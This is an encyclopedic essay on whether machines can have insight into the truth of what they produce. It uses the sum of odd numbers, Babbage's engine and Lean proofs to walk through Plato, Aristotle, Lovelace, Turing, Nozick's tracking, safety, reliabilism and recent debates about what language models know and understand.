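# Can machines have insight into the truth of the statements they produce?

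## Being right, knowing, and seeing why

In philosophy, insight into the truth of a statement usually means recognising that it is true by grasping why it is true. Whether machines can have such insight is a question for the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of mind and, for mathematical statements, the philosophy of mathematics. Several lesser achievements are easy to confuse with insight. A machine that prints sentences at random will print some true ones, and a pocket calculator produces true ones reliably. Understanding what a sentence means is a further achievement, and understanding why it is true is another. People who disagree about machine insight often have different achievements in mind, and a simple arithmetic example helps to distinguish them.

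The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and the first twenty odd numbers, from 1 to 39, add up to 400. Suppose that four sources can each produce this theorem or instances of it: a stored table, a program that adds, a program that prints a proof, and a person who sees why the theorem is true.

### Four producers of one truth

The table is a file of a thousand rows. The entry for 20 is 400, and the entry for 1,000 is 1,000,000. If whoever filled it in made no mistakes, every answer it gives is right. But it has no row 1,001, and if the entry for 20 were wrong, nothing in the other 999 rows would correct it. The file also doesn't contain the general theorem, which covers every n.

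The adding program has no such limit. For 1,001 it carries out the additions and prints 1,002,001, and it can go on as far as time and memory allow. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a machine of this kind, the Difference Engine. Menabrea explained its principle using the square numbers in *On the Mathematical Principles of the Analytical Engine* (1842). Three dials start with needle A on 9, needle B on 5 and needle C on 2. The hammer of dial C strikes twice and moves needle B to 7, the next odd number. The hammer of dial B then strikes seven times and moves needle A from 9 to 16, the next square. Repeating the cycle produces all the squares in order. But the machine only produces instances one at a time, and never the theorem that this will always happen, which covers infinitely many of them.

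The proof-printing program does produce the general statement, along with a proof by induction, which shows that the theorem holds for n = 1 and that if it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. The next odd number after the first n is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², as in ThatsMaths' *Proofs without Words* (2023). A reader who checks the proof can be sure of the theorem for every n. But the program may only be copying out stored text, in which case it is a table with one row.

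The person draws one dot in a corner, then three dots around it in an L, then five around those, and the figure is still a square after each L. Each L has two more dots than the last because one new dot goes on the end of each arm, as cs4fn's *Proof without words* explains. The border that turns a square of side k − 1 into a square of side k has k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1 dots, which is the k-th odd number. Someone who has seen this can use it to work out related sums. The first n even numbers must add up to n² + n, because each is one more than the matching odd number. If the sum of odd numbers starts at 3, the corner dot is missing, so the total is always one short of a square. The person is also slow and, over a thousand additions, much more likely than the adding program to make a mistake.

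The person's reason is also present, in some form, in the printed proof, because the line of algebra at the centre of the induction is the L-shaped border written in symbols. Another proof gives a clearer contrast between following a proof and seeing why its result is true. The running totals of the odd numbers must follow some quadratic formula in n, since their second differences are constant. Two quadratic formulas that agree at three values agree everywhere, and the totals agree with n² at 1, 2 and 3, so they always equal n². A reader could follow every step of this valid proof and still wonder why the totals should be squares. *On Automating Diagrammatic Proofs of Arithmetic Arguments* (Jamnik, Bundy and Green, 1999) makes the general point that people trust the steps of a formal proof because logicians have shown the underlying rules to be sound, meaning that they never lead from truths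 to a falsehood, yet the steps often give no intuitive sense of the theorem's truth.

The theorem also has more than one explanation. *Developing new picture proofs that the sums of the first n odd integers are squares* (2023) includes an argument that starts with the sum of all the numbers from 1 to 2n and subtracts the even ones. The full sum is n(2n + 1), the even numbers add up to n(n + 1), and the difference is n². The paper illustrates this with a picture in which removing triangles leaves a square. Someone who knows only the L-shapes has a reason why the theorem is true, but perhaps no single explanation is *the* reason.

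A machine can also do part of the proof with the L-shapes. Jamnik and colleagues wrote their program, DIAMOND, in answer to the mathematician Roger Penrose, who had claimed in a 1995 lecture that machines could not carry out proofs of this kind. A user shows DIAMOND how to cut up two particular squares, say of sides 15 and 16. The cuts slice off an L and then strip pairs of dots from its ends until one dot remains, so an L from a square of side n has 2(n − 1) + 1 dots. The program extracts the pattern common to the two examples as a general procedure, and a further induction can establish that the procedure works for every n. DIAMOND is evidence that a program can work with the structure of the picture, but not that it can find or see such a picture, because the user chooses the cuts. Anyone who grants insight to the person but denies it to every machine therefore has to base the distinction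 on something other than that structure.

### True opinion, knowledge and the reason why

The distinctions behind the example appear in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates compares a man who knows the road to the town of Larissa with a man who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Both will lead travellers to the right place, so Meno asks why anyone should prize knowledge above true opinion. Socrates answers that true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless their owner tied them down. True opinions do good while they stay, but they do not stay for long unless someone "makes them fast with causal reasoning", which turns them into knowledge. Soothsayers, on this account, say many true things under inspiration but know nothing of what they say.

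Plato's tether keeps an opinion in place and supplies a reason for it. These go together in people, but a machine can have the first without the second. The table of squares is more stable than human beliefs, which can be forgotten or abandoned under pressure, yet it contains no causal reasoning. If stability were the only advantage of knowledge, the table would have that advantage. Later philosophers have proposed conditions such as sensitivity and safety to state more exactly what being right by more than luck requires, but those conditions don't address reasons either.

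In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle holds that we have scientific knowledge of a fact when we know the cause on which it depends and know that it could not be otherwise. Suppose someone proves separately, for equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles, that the angles add up to two right angles. Although these three kinds include every triangle, Aristotle says this person does not yet know, except in a sophist's sense, that *triangles* have the property, because nothing in the three proofs connects it with being a triangle. By the same reasoning, an adding program that ran forever and was right about every n would still lack this kind of knowledge.

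Aristotle's best-known example concerns the planets, which do not twinkle as the stars do. From the premise that whatever does not twinkle is near, one can prove that the planets are near. He says this proof is sound but gives only the fact, because the planets' nearness causes them not to twinkle, rather than the other way round. An argument that starts from their nearness gives the reason why they do not twinkle. He adds that one can learn the fact and the reason together. Someone standing on the moon during an eclipse would see the earth blocking the light, and so would know at once that there was an eclipse and why. The person looking at the L-shapes is in much the same position.

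According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several scholars think that the Greek word *epistēmē*, traditionally translated as "knowledge", is closer to what English speakers now call understanding. Julia Annas, for instance, notes that for Plato a person with *epistēmē* has a systematic understanding and not just a collection of truths. On that reading, *epistēmē* in the *Meno* already requires more than reliability.

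### Lovelace and Jefferson

Writers asked these questions about machines before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Menabrea's memoir on the Analytical Engine, Babbage's plan for a machine that could follow any sequence of operations punched on cards. Menabrea had called the engine an automaton and "not a thinking being". In her *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace agreed that readers should not expect too much of it. She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and could follow analysis (the working out of mathematical consequences), but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

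Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything is about discovery, not insight. A program that combined symbols at random might find a new theorem without any insight, and a pupil can have full insight into a theorem that is two thousand years old. The remark was a fair description of the engine, but the limit she described was in what people then knew how to put on its punched cards. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think otherwise, but that the engine, with enough storage and speed, could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that did originate things.

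A century later, in his Lister Oration of June 1949, *The mind of mechanical man*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and not by "the chance fall of symbols". It would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". This combines two demands, that the work come from thought and that the machine be self-aware. Neither quite requires a machine to grasp why a statement is true, but some philosophers hold that insight must be conscious, and for them Jefferson's demand is part of the question.

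Turing objected that, on the strictest reading, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same would apply to other people. He suggested asking the machine further questions, as examiners do when they suspect that a student has learnt something "parrot fashion". His imagined examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it would not scan. The questions about even numbers and the missing corner dot are of the same kind, and the table has no answers to them. It is harder to say how much good answers would prove, since an examiner has to infer what produced them.

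### Language models and proof assistants

The debate is now mostly about language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers train the network to continue text by adjusting the weights until its predictions fit a vast body of writing, then usually train it further to answer questions and solve problems.

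The network turns input text into output probabilities by computing many intermediate lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The activations depend on the input text, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. Researchers can record the activations, look for patterns that go with some property of the text, and change them to see whether the output changes too, which no examiner can do with a student.

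A language model asked for the sum of the first twenty odd numbers will print 400. It might do so as the table does, because the formula appears in many textbooks, or it might add the numbers or use a procedure based on how squares grow. It can also print the induction proof and describe the L-shapes. Its output doesn't show which of the four producers it most resembles, and it may resemble different ones on different questions.

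In a formal proof, every step follows a stated rule and is written precisely enough for a program to check. Lean, the best-known proof assistant, is software for writing and checking such proofs. A small program at its centre, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. To prove the odd-number theorem in Lean, a user states it in Lean's language and supplies the starting case and the step from n to n + 1. If the kernel accepts them, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

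People still have to check what the axioms are and whether the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean. Both questions came up in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's language model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean version ran to 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) set out the theorems as Lean states them and explained why they amount to the hypothesis and its generalisation. He also compiled every file, listed the axioms, replayed the proof through Lean's kernel and ran it through a second kernel written independently by other programmers. Every check passed, and none required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true.

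### Why it is true, and why the system produced it

Someone who asks "Why 16?" of a machine's answer may want to know why the first four odd numbers add up to 16, or why the machine printed 16. The numbers add up to 16 because an L of seven dots completes a square of side four. Babbage's dials reach 16 because a hammer struck seven times while a needle stood at 9. The two explanations resemble each other because Babbage designed the motions to match the sums. If needle C is set to 3 instead of 2, the mechanism runs just as smoothly, but needle A goes from 9 to 17, which is not a square, and nothing in the dials detects the error.

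Turing distinguished two kinds of machine error. An "error of functioning" is a fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designer intended. An "error of conclusion" is a false statement in the output, which can arise only once someone attaches a meaning to that output. A machine in perfect working order might repeatedly type "0 = 1". Lovelace had noticed the same thing about the Analytical Engine, whose cards could give it wrong orders even if its mechanism was unerring. A broken machine can also print a true statement.

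People can also be right about something, and even know it, without seeing why it is true. An astronomer who infers that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle has a true belief and good evidence for it, but the lack of twinkling does not make the planets near. Most people who know the odd-number theorem believe it because a teacher told them.

Insight seems to require that what makes a statement true is also what leads the speaker to assert it. Two students might both assert the theorem and draw the L-shapes when an examiner asks why it is true. One accepts the theorem because of what the drawing shows. The other memorised the formula and the drawing together, and would still assert the formula if the textbook had printed a drawing that proved nothing. Their explanations of the theorem are equally good, and the students differ only in what led them to assert it. A language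 model that has learned from a great deal of well-explained mathematics could be like either student. The explanation it prints doesn't settle which, because that explanation is another output with its own cause. The result itself isn't much help either, since a purely numerical result, as Lovelace remarked, comes out "bearing no traces of the data or the processes" behind it. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to change the problem and see whether and how the answer changes, or look at the model's activations.

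## What it takes to track the truth

Several modern theories of knowledge also center on whether an answer would change if the facts changed. These theories grew out of cases in which someone is right by luck. Bertrand Russell imagined a person who looks at a clock at noon and believes it is noon, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true, and the person has a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but looking ten minutes later would have produced a false belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published similar cases and convinced most philosophers that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Philosophers then tried to say how a belief must depend on the facts to count as knowledge, and most of the conditions they proposed make sense for machines as well as for people.

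### Nozick's four conditions

One proposal was that the fact has to help cause the belief. But it is hard to see how a fact about odd numbers could cause anything, and Robert Nozick thought that a causal theory suited mathematics badly. His alternative appeared in 1981 in *Philosophical Explanations*, and in abridged form as *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988). A person S knows a statement p when:

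1. p is true;
2. S believes p;
3. if p were not true, S would not believe p, or ¬p □→ ¬B(p);
4. if p were true, S would believe p, or p □→ B(p).

The boxed arrow stands for "if this were the case, that would be the case". Philosophers usually explain it with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The third condition, called sensitivity, holds if S doesn't believe p in the worlds where p is false but which otherwise differ least from the actual world. Worlds that differ more don't matter. A belief that meets both the third and fourth conditions "tracks the truth", in Nozick's phrase. The person with the stopped clock fails the third condition, because the clock would have led them to the same belief at ten past twelve.

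Nozick needed the fourth condition for cases like this one. Operators keep a man floating in a tank and stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank having his brain stimulated. His belief is true, and it is partly caused by the fact that makes it true. It is also sensitive, because he would not believe it if he were not in the tank. But the operators could just as well have given him some other belief, including the false belief that he was not in a tank, so he might easily have missed the truth. Similarly, a monitor displaying the sentence "This monitor is on" never displays it when it is false, but whether the sentence appears at all depends on what someone typed.

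The conditions also have to be relative to a method. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. She still knows that he is well, because she is looking at him. The amended condition, ¬p □→ ¬B(p by M), considers only what she would believe by the method M that she actually uses. The same qualification applies to language models, since a model may recall one answer and calculate the next, and the recalled answer can be sensitive when the calculated one is not.

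### Safety and reliability

S's belief that p is sensitive when S would not believe p if p were false, and safe when p would be true if S believed it. This version of safety, which Ernest Sosa proposed in 1999 and which is written B(p) □→ p, is the contrapositive of sensitivity. An ordinary "if … then" statement is equivalent to its contrapositive, but a statement about what would have happened need not be, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* shows with an example from David Lewis. Suppose that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, because he may have stayed at home only to avoid her.

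Duncan Pritchard based his version of safety on an analysis of luck. Someone who survives a sniper's bullet is luckier if it misses by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre, because less would have had to change for it to hit. He counts a belief as safe if, whenever the person forms it in the same way, it is true in all the very close worlds and in most of the other nearby ones. Sosa and Timothy Williamson, another defender of safety, allow no false belief in any close world.

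A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Most people believe that they are not brains in vats, fed false experiences by a computer. If the world is roughly as it seems, no nearby world contains such a vat, so the belief could not easily have been false. But it is not sensitive, because a brain in a vat would believe the same thing. Nozick therefore had to accept the awkward conclusion that people know they have hands, and know that anyone with hands is not a handless brain in a vat, yet do not know that they are not handless brains in vats. Many philosophers prefer safety because it avoids this result.

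Alvin Goldman described a case in which a belief is sensitive but unsafe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to show the correct figure of 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another close world she reads the thermometer and forms a false belief, so her actual belief is unsafe. Her belief is sensitive only because of the interruption, which has nothing to do with the thermometer.

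Goldman's own theory, process reliabilism, is mainly about justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one whose results are mostly true. He left the required proportion vague, though it must be well above half. Perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. Reasoning needs a separate condition, because even perfect reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. It has to be conditionally reliable, so that true inputs generally lead to true outputs, and the beliefs it starts from must themselves be justified. Similarly, an adding program is conditionally reliable, since its totals are right only if the user typed the right numbers.

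On this theory, the history of a belief matters to whether it is justified. Suppose Arthur justifiably believes two things that together imply p, and also believes p, but only because he would like it to be true. Although he has an excellent argument for p, his belief in p is unjustified because the argument played no part in producing it. Like the student who memorised the formula and the drawing together, Arthur has a good reason available but does not believe because of it.

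### Statements that could not have been false

Nozick accepted that sensitivity could not be a condition for knowing necessary truths, which are true in every possible world. Sensitivity concerns what S would believe if p were false. There is no world in which the first n odd numbers fail to add up to n², so on the usual reading the condition is automatically met. Sosa's version of safety has the same defect, because if p is true in every world, it is true in every world in which S believes it, however S came by the belief.

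A rubber stamp that prints "The sum of the first n odd numbers is n²" would therefore pass every test so far, if we count printing as believing. The statement is true, the stamp prints it whatever happens, and it could never print it falsely. But a stamp cut with "n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n" would print its sentence just as steadily, and that sentence is false. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 41². Neither stamp's operation depends on whether its sentence is true.

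Pritchard and Williamson address the problem by considering other statements that the same method could have produced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The person ends up believing the first, a necessary truth that could not have been false. But the same method could easily have led them to believe the second, which is false, so they do not know that 42 × 17 = 714. Epistemologists call a method locally reliable if it does well on one particular statement and globally reliable if it does well over a range of them. Only global reliability distinguishes a good method from a coin toss when the statement is a necessary truth.

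This repair detects wrong answers but not missing ones, as the stored table of a thousand rows shows. Suppose the neighbouring questions are the sums of the first n odd numbers for every n from 1 to 2,000. The table gives 1,000 right answers, 1,000 blanks and no wrong answers. It meets the standard of safety perfectly, because safety rules out false answers and a blank is not one. The same allowance seems right for people. Someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if they might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the road.

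The table fails a general version of Nozick's fourth condition, which would require it to produce the right answer wherever there is one. The table stops at 1,000, so it covers all of the questions up to 1,000, half of those up to 2,000 and one in a thousand of those up to a million, whereas the adding program covers all of them, given enough time. The stamp covers hardly any of the questions near its own. A device can make very few errors simply by not answering, so error and coverage are separate measurements.

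Suppose someone alters the table so that it repeats its last entry whenever it has no row for a number. At 1,001 it now prints 1,000,000 instead of 1,002,001. Whether its answer at 20 is still safe depends on how one describes the method. Reading off the row for n never fails, but printing whatever the file returns fails for half of the numbers up to 2,000. This is the generality problem, and reliabilists have no agreed solution to it. Williamson favours fine distinctions between methods. Someone who looks at a pencil on a nearby desk knows that it is there, even if they would be guessing from a hundred metres away, so close and distant looking should count as different methods. But if the distinctions are fine enough, any lucky success can be attributed to a method that never fails. The choice of neighbouring questions raises the same difficulty, because too narrow a range would count the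 stamp as tracking the truth, and too wide a range would deny that a child who is bad at geometry can track the truth in arithmetic.

Circumstances can vary as well as questions. Suppose a clerk filled in the table by hand, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip on each row, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 1,000 entries right would be 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37 per cent. A perfect table would therefore be partly due to luck, and nobody could tell this by inspecting its entries. If a second clerk checked every row, the table would be more trustworthy even though no digit had changed. The table's reliability comes from the people who made it, and what kind of knowledge language models can have depends partly on how far the same is true of them.

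### Norman, Truetemp and the chicken-sexers

A method may pass all of these tests even though its user has no reason to trust it. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day, through clairvoyance, he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or sensation. The belief is true, and Norman would not have formed it if the President had been elsewhere. BonJour judged that Norman is not justified in holding it.

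In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is 104 degrees, accepts the thought and never wonders where it came from. Lehrer held that Truetemp has correct information but does not know the temperature, because he has no idea whether the thought is correct.

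BonJour and Lehrer defend internalism, the view that justification depends on reasons the believer can access. To Norman, his belief is no different from a hunch, and someone who trusted such hunches would usually be wrong. Internalists also describe a case in which beliefs seem justified even though they are formed unreliably. A demon gives his victims false experiences, but these are just like everyone else's experiences, and the victims respond to them sensibly. Externalists, who hold that the right connection to the facts can be enough for justification whether or not the believer is aware of it, may answer that the victims have less evidence than they think. Williamson, for example, identifies a person's evidence with what they know.

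Some externalists accept that Norman knows where the President is, and add that he does not know that he knows. Others try to explain why people think he lacks knowledge. Goldman suggested in 1992 that people carry mental lists of reliable and unreliable ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance sounds unreliable to them, so they refuse to call Norman justified even after hearing that his power never fails. This may well be how people judge, but it leaves open whether they judge correctly, and a new kind of machine would not be on anyone's list at first. Jack Lyons adds the condition that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. An implant fails that condition, and so does clairvoyance that begins with a recent accident. A neural network trained within a fixed architecture would come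 closer to meeting it than Truetemp's device does, although Lyons took perception as his model.

The case of the chicken-sexers prompts the opposite intuition. In the version that philosophers discuss, hatchery workers sort day-old chicks into males and females with great accuracy but cannot say how they do it. Most people would readily say that the workers know which chicks are female. An externalist can point to their accuracy, but an internalist can reply that the workers have a reason to trust their judgement, because they learn how often they were right once the chicks grow up. The test case is a beginner who sorts perfectly from the first day and has never heard the results. This beginner is in the same position as Norman, so people who deny that Norman has knowledge should deny it here too, even though the beginner's skill seems much less strange than Norman's.

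Sosa accepts part of each side's view by distinguishing animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief from a reliable source. Reflective knowledge also requires the person to have some view of where the belief came from and why that source can be trusted. Norman, Truetemp and the beginner could all have animal knowledge, but only the sorter who has seen the records has reflective knowledge. The second requirement must have a limit, because if knowing always required knowing that one's method was sound, one would also need to know that the method for checking it was sound, and so on without end. Even the experienced sorter's reason is only a reason to trust the sorter, and does not identify anything about the chick.

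### Belief and the thermometer

All of these theories are stated in terms of belief. A good thermometer shows 38 when the temperature is 38, and would have shown something else if the temperature had been different, so it meets the third and fourth conditions if "believes" is replaced with "shows". In 1973 David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. The comparison helps explain how knowledge can be a natural relation between a creature and its surroundings, but few people would say a thermometer knows anything.

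A thermometer tracks temperature but is usually said to have no beliefs, because it does nothing further with its reading. A person who believes that a child has a temperature of 38°C may conclude that the child is ill, cancel a trip, and change their mind on learning that the child has just had a hot bath. Someone who believes a statement can reason from it, act on it and revise it. Tracking requires none of these abilities, so we can measure how well a device tracks the truth before settling whether it has beliefs. This makes tracking the more useful notion for machines.

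Language models are harder to classify than thermometers. A model can combine a statement in its input with others, draw conclusions and withdraw an answer when given contrary evidence. But it can also print a statement without accepting it. A model that writes dialogue for a character who thinks the earth is flat prints many falsehoods, but these are not evidence of whether it tracks the truth when someone asks it plainly what shape the earth is. To judge whether a model tracks the truth, one therefore has to specify how people question it, just as Nozick had to specify a method.

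*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that people may describe a system as having beliefs whenever this helps to predict what it will do. Supposing that a chess program "believes" a bishop is under threat, for example, can help an opponent anticipate its moves. Freire and colleagues treat this as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the program's real nature. By that standard, people can easily describe language models as having beliefs, but the description is then weak evidence that the models know things.

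### What kind of knowledge language models might have

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, propose that language models have "instrumental knowledge". A system has it if it performs well on a wide enough range of tasks, with answers that are often relevant and approximately true. They contrast it with worldly knowledge, which people have when they use a mental model of how things are and behave to understand a statement. A translation program might have instrumental knowledge with little worldly knowledge, since it could learn which phrases correspond across two languages without any model of what the phrases are about.

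Yildirim and Paul also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on two versions of the same question. They asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and all ten answers correctly favoured the ball on the box. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, eight of ten answers favoured the cube on the sphere, although the physical situation is the same. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases sounded, which works for common wordings and fails for rare ones. If so, its ten correct answers were unsafe in the way the coin-tosser's belief was, because the same method gives wrong answers to a very similar question. Two questions put to a 2023 model are weak evidence about current models, but the same kind of test can be given to any model.

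Yildirim and Paul think a network trained on text could acquire worldly knowledge. To predict a great deal of text with a limited number of weights, a network has to compress it, and one way to do that is to recover the process that produced the text. Their main evidence is a small network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could read the full state of the board from the network's activations, and when they altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. But the training data included more than a million examples from a game with only 64 squares. A study of colour words found a much weaker match, with a correlation of about 0.2 between the similarities inside language models and those people perceive. Yildirim and Paul expected models to acquire mostly instrumental knowledge, with partial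 worldly knowledge where a task required it.

In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject even the limited claim. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and the abacus is not clever at arithmetic. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which psychologists use for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions. They argue that no amount of prediction adds up to an understanding of making something happen. Someone who sees green, yellow and red lights repeating on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them, or what would make them stop.

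The comparison with a map is less decisive than it looks, because a map gives no directions until someone reads it, while a language model produces new answers to questions its makers never considered. People built the model to serve their own purposes, but that doesn't by itself settle whether it knows anything, just as training a guide dog doesn't settle what the dog knows. The argument about the lights is stronger, because it identifies something a predictor could lack even if it were right every time. It applies most directly to networks trained only to continue text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system according to the results of its outputs, is closer to the learning from consequences that the three critics have in mind, though how much a model learns about causes this way is still an open question.

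Freire and colleagues raise another concern, that a researcher may be able to read information from a network's activations that the network does not use. The Othello experiment partly addresses this, because the altered boards show that this network did use the information. They do not show how it would perform with a changed rule or a larger board, and Freire and colleagues conclude that structured representations do not settle whether a network has knowledge.

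Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, applies Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge to neural networks. Hila argues that they have something like animal knowledge because they generalise from data and contain rich representations of it. They lack reflective knowledge because they have no access to the reasons why their information is well founded, and they cannot check it against the world, since people choose the data they learn from. Hila describes them as reliable transmitters of what people have already reasoned out.

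One objection is that a model's reliability usually varies by subject. Hila acknowledges that models invent facts. If they do so much more often on some subjects than on others, we have to grant them animal knowledge subject by subject, according to their measured accuracy. The idea of transmission also fits mathematical discovery badly, because a model that helps to find a new proof cannot be passing on one that somebody had already reasoned out. A defender could reply that the model recombines methods which people have justified and that a proof assistant checks the proof, but then the model is doing more than passing on established results. Hila also claims that reflective access cannot be formalised mathematically and so, for now, cannot be engineered. This claim needs more argument than it gets. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model has any access to how it reaches its answers.

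Hila's main example of reflective knowledge comes from mathematics. Hila holds that nobody can justify the existence of transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, without understanding the proof. But the definition Hila adopts requires "an awareness of the reliability of their belief-forming process", which is different from understanding a proof. A mathematician who uses Lean's kernel to check a proof too long to read can know that the theorem is true and that the checking method is reliable without understanding a single step of the proof.

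## Understanding a statement and understanding why it is true

A mathematician who relies on Lean's kernel to check a proof too long to read still understands what the theorem means. This is called comprehension. The mathematician lacks explanatory understanding, which is grasping why the theorem is true. People use "understand" for both, so two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it understands.

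### Comprehension without an explanation

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand this. The child can also check that 6, 8 and 9 don't give a counterexample with n = 3, because 6³ + 8³ is 728 and 9³ is 729. But this doesn't show the child why there are no counterexamples. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is more than a hundred pages long and depends on the theory of elliptic curves, which are not part of the theorem's statement.

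It is harder to construct a case in which someone understands why a statement is true without understanding the statement. Suppose a clerk who has never studied algebra is told that, for any mark x, "x ∘ e" may be replaced with "x", and so may "f ∘ x". The first rule turns "f ∘ e" into "f" and the second turns it into "e", so the clerk concludes that f and e are interchangeable. The clerk can follow every step and can see that the argument needs both rules. The same steps prove that there is only one zero if ∘ stands for addition, and that there is only one number 1 if it stands for multiplication.

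The clerk knows nothing about this and grasps only why some marks lead to others. Until somebody says what ∘ means, there is no statement whose truth the argument explains. So a person can grasp the structure of an argument without understanding what it says, but probably cannot understand why a statement is true without understanding the statement. Similarly, in John Searle's Chinese Room, a person answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, without understanding Chinese.

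Comprehension also has degrees. In Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?*, the philosopher Michael Strevens quotes a line of ancient Greek that means "The moon has set". Readers who don't know Greek don't understand the line, but they know what it is for the moon to set. As a boy, Strevens had the opposite problem with chemistry. He could say that covalent bonds hold water molecules together, but to him "covalent" was little more than a glamorous technical word.

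### Grasping an explanation

Much of the debate about explanatory understanding concerns a case from Duncan Pritchard. A family's house burns down, and a young child learns from a reliable adult that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard holds that the child knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because the child has no idea how faulty wiring might start a fire.

Alison Hills makes the same point about moral reasons. Someone might learn from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, yet have no answer when asked about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions. For Hills, someone who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, can follow another person's explanation of p, explain p in their own words, infer p from q and, given p, supply q as the reason. They can also do the last two with a similar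 p′ and q′. A pupil who has only memorised the L-shapes might manage the explanation for odd numbers but would be unable to answer the same question about even numbers.

In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm tries to explain what lies behind such abilities. The child might simply accept what the adult says and repeat it to friends, or might grasp that the house would not have burned down if the wiring had been sound. Grimm holds that understanding consists in grasping this kind of dependence. He draws a parallel with someone who relies on a calculator for 207 + 86 = 293. This person knows a necessary truth but doesn't see that the sum could not be anything else. Telling them that it is necessary wouldn't help, since they would only be accepting one more thing on trust.

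People who grasp a dependence can answer what James Woodward calls "What if things had been different?" questions. Some can answer more of them than others, so understanding comes in degrees. A cook understands that chopping onions makes her eyes water. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can add that another vegetable containing them would do the same, and that an onion bred without them would not. Grimm therefore credits the child with a little understanding and the fire chief with much more. He argues that if understanding required the full mechanism, it might require everything down to basic physics, and hardly anyone would understand anything.

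Mathematics has no causes in the ordinary sense, but Grimm allows for other kinds of dependence. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, and her widowhood depended on his death even though his death did not physically act on her. Similarly, the total of the first n odd numbers depends on the L-shaped borders. The total could not have been different, but a person who grasps the dependence can say how it would change if each border had one more dot.

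Strevens holds that understanding why something is so means grasping a correct explanation of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he thinks a deductive argument is explanatory only if its steps represent the steps by which causes produce the effect, so that someone who sees why the conclusion follows also grasps how the effect came about. This excludes Aristotle's proof that the planets are near, which reasons from effect to cause. Strevens adds that a person must apprehend each part of an explanation directly, not just know that it holds. He concedes that philosophers and psychologists don't have much of a theory of direct grasp.

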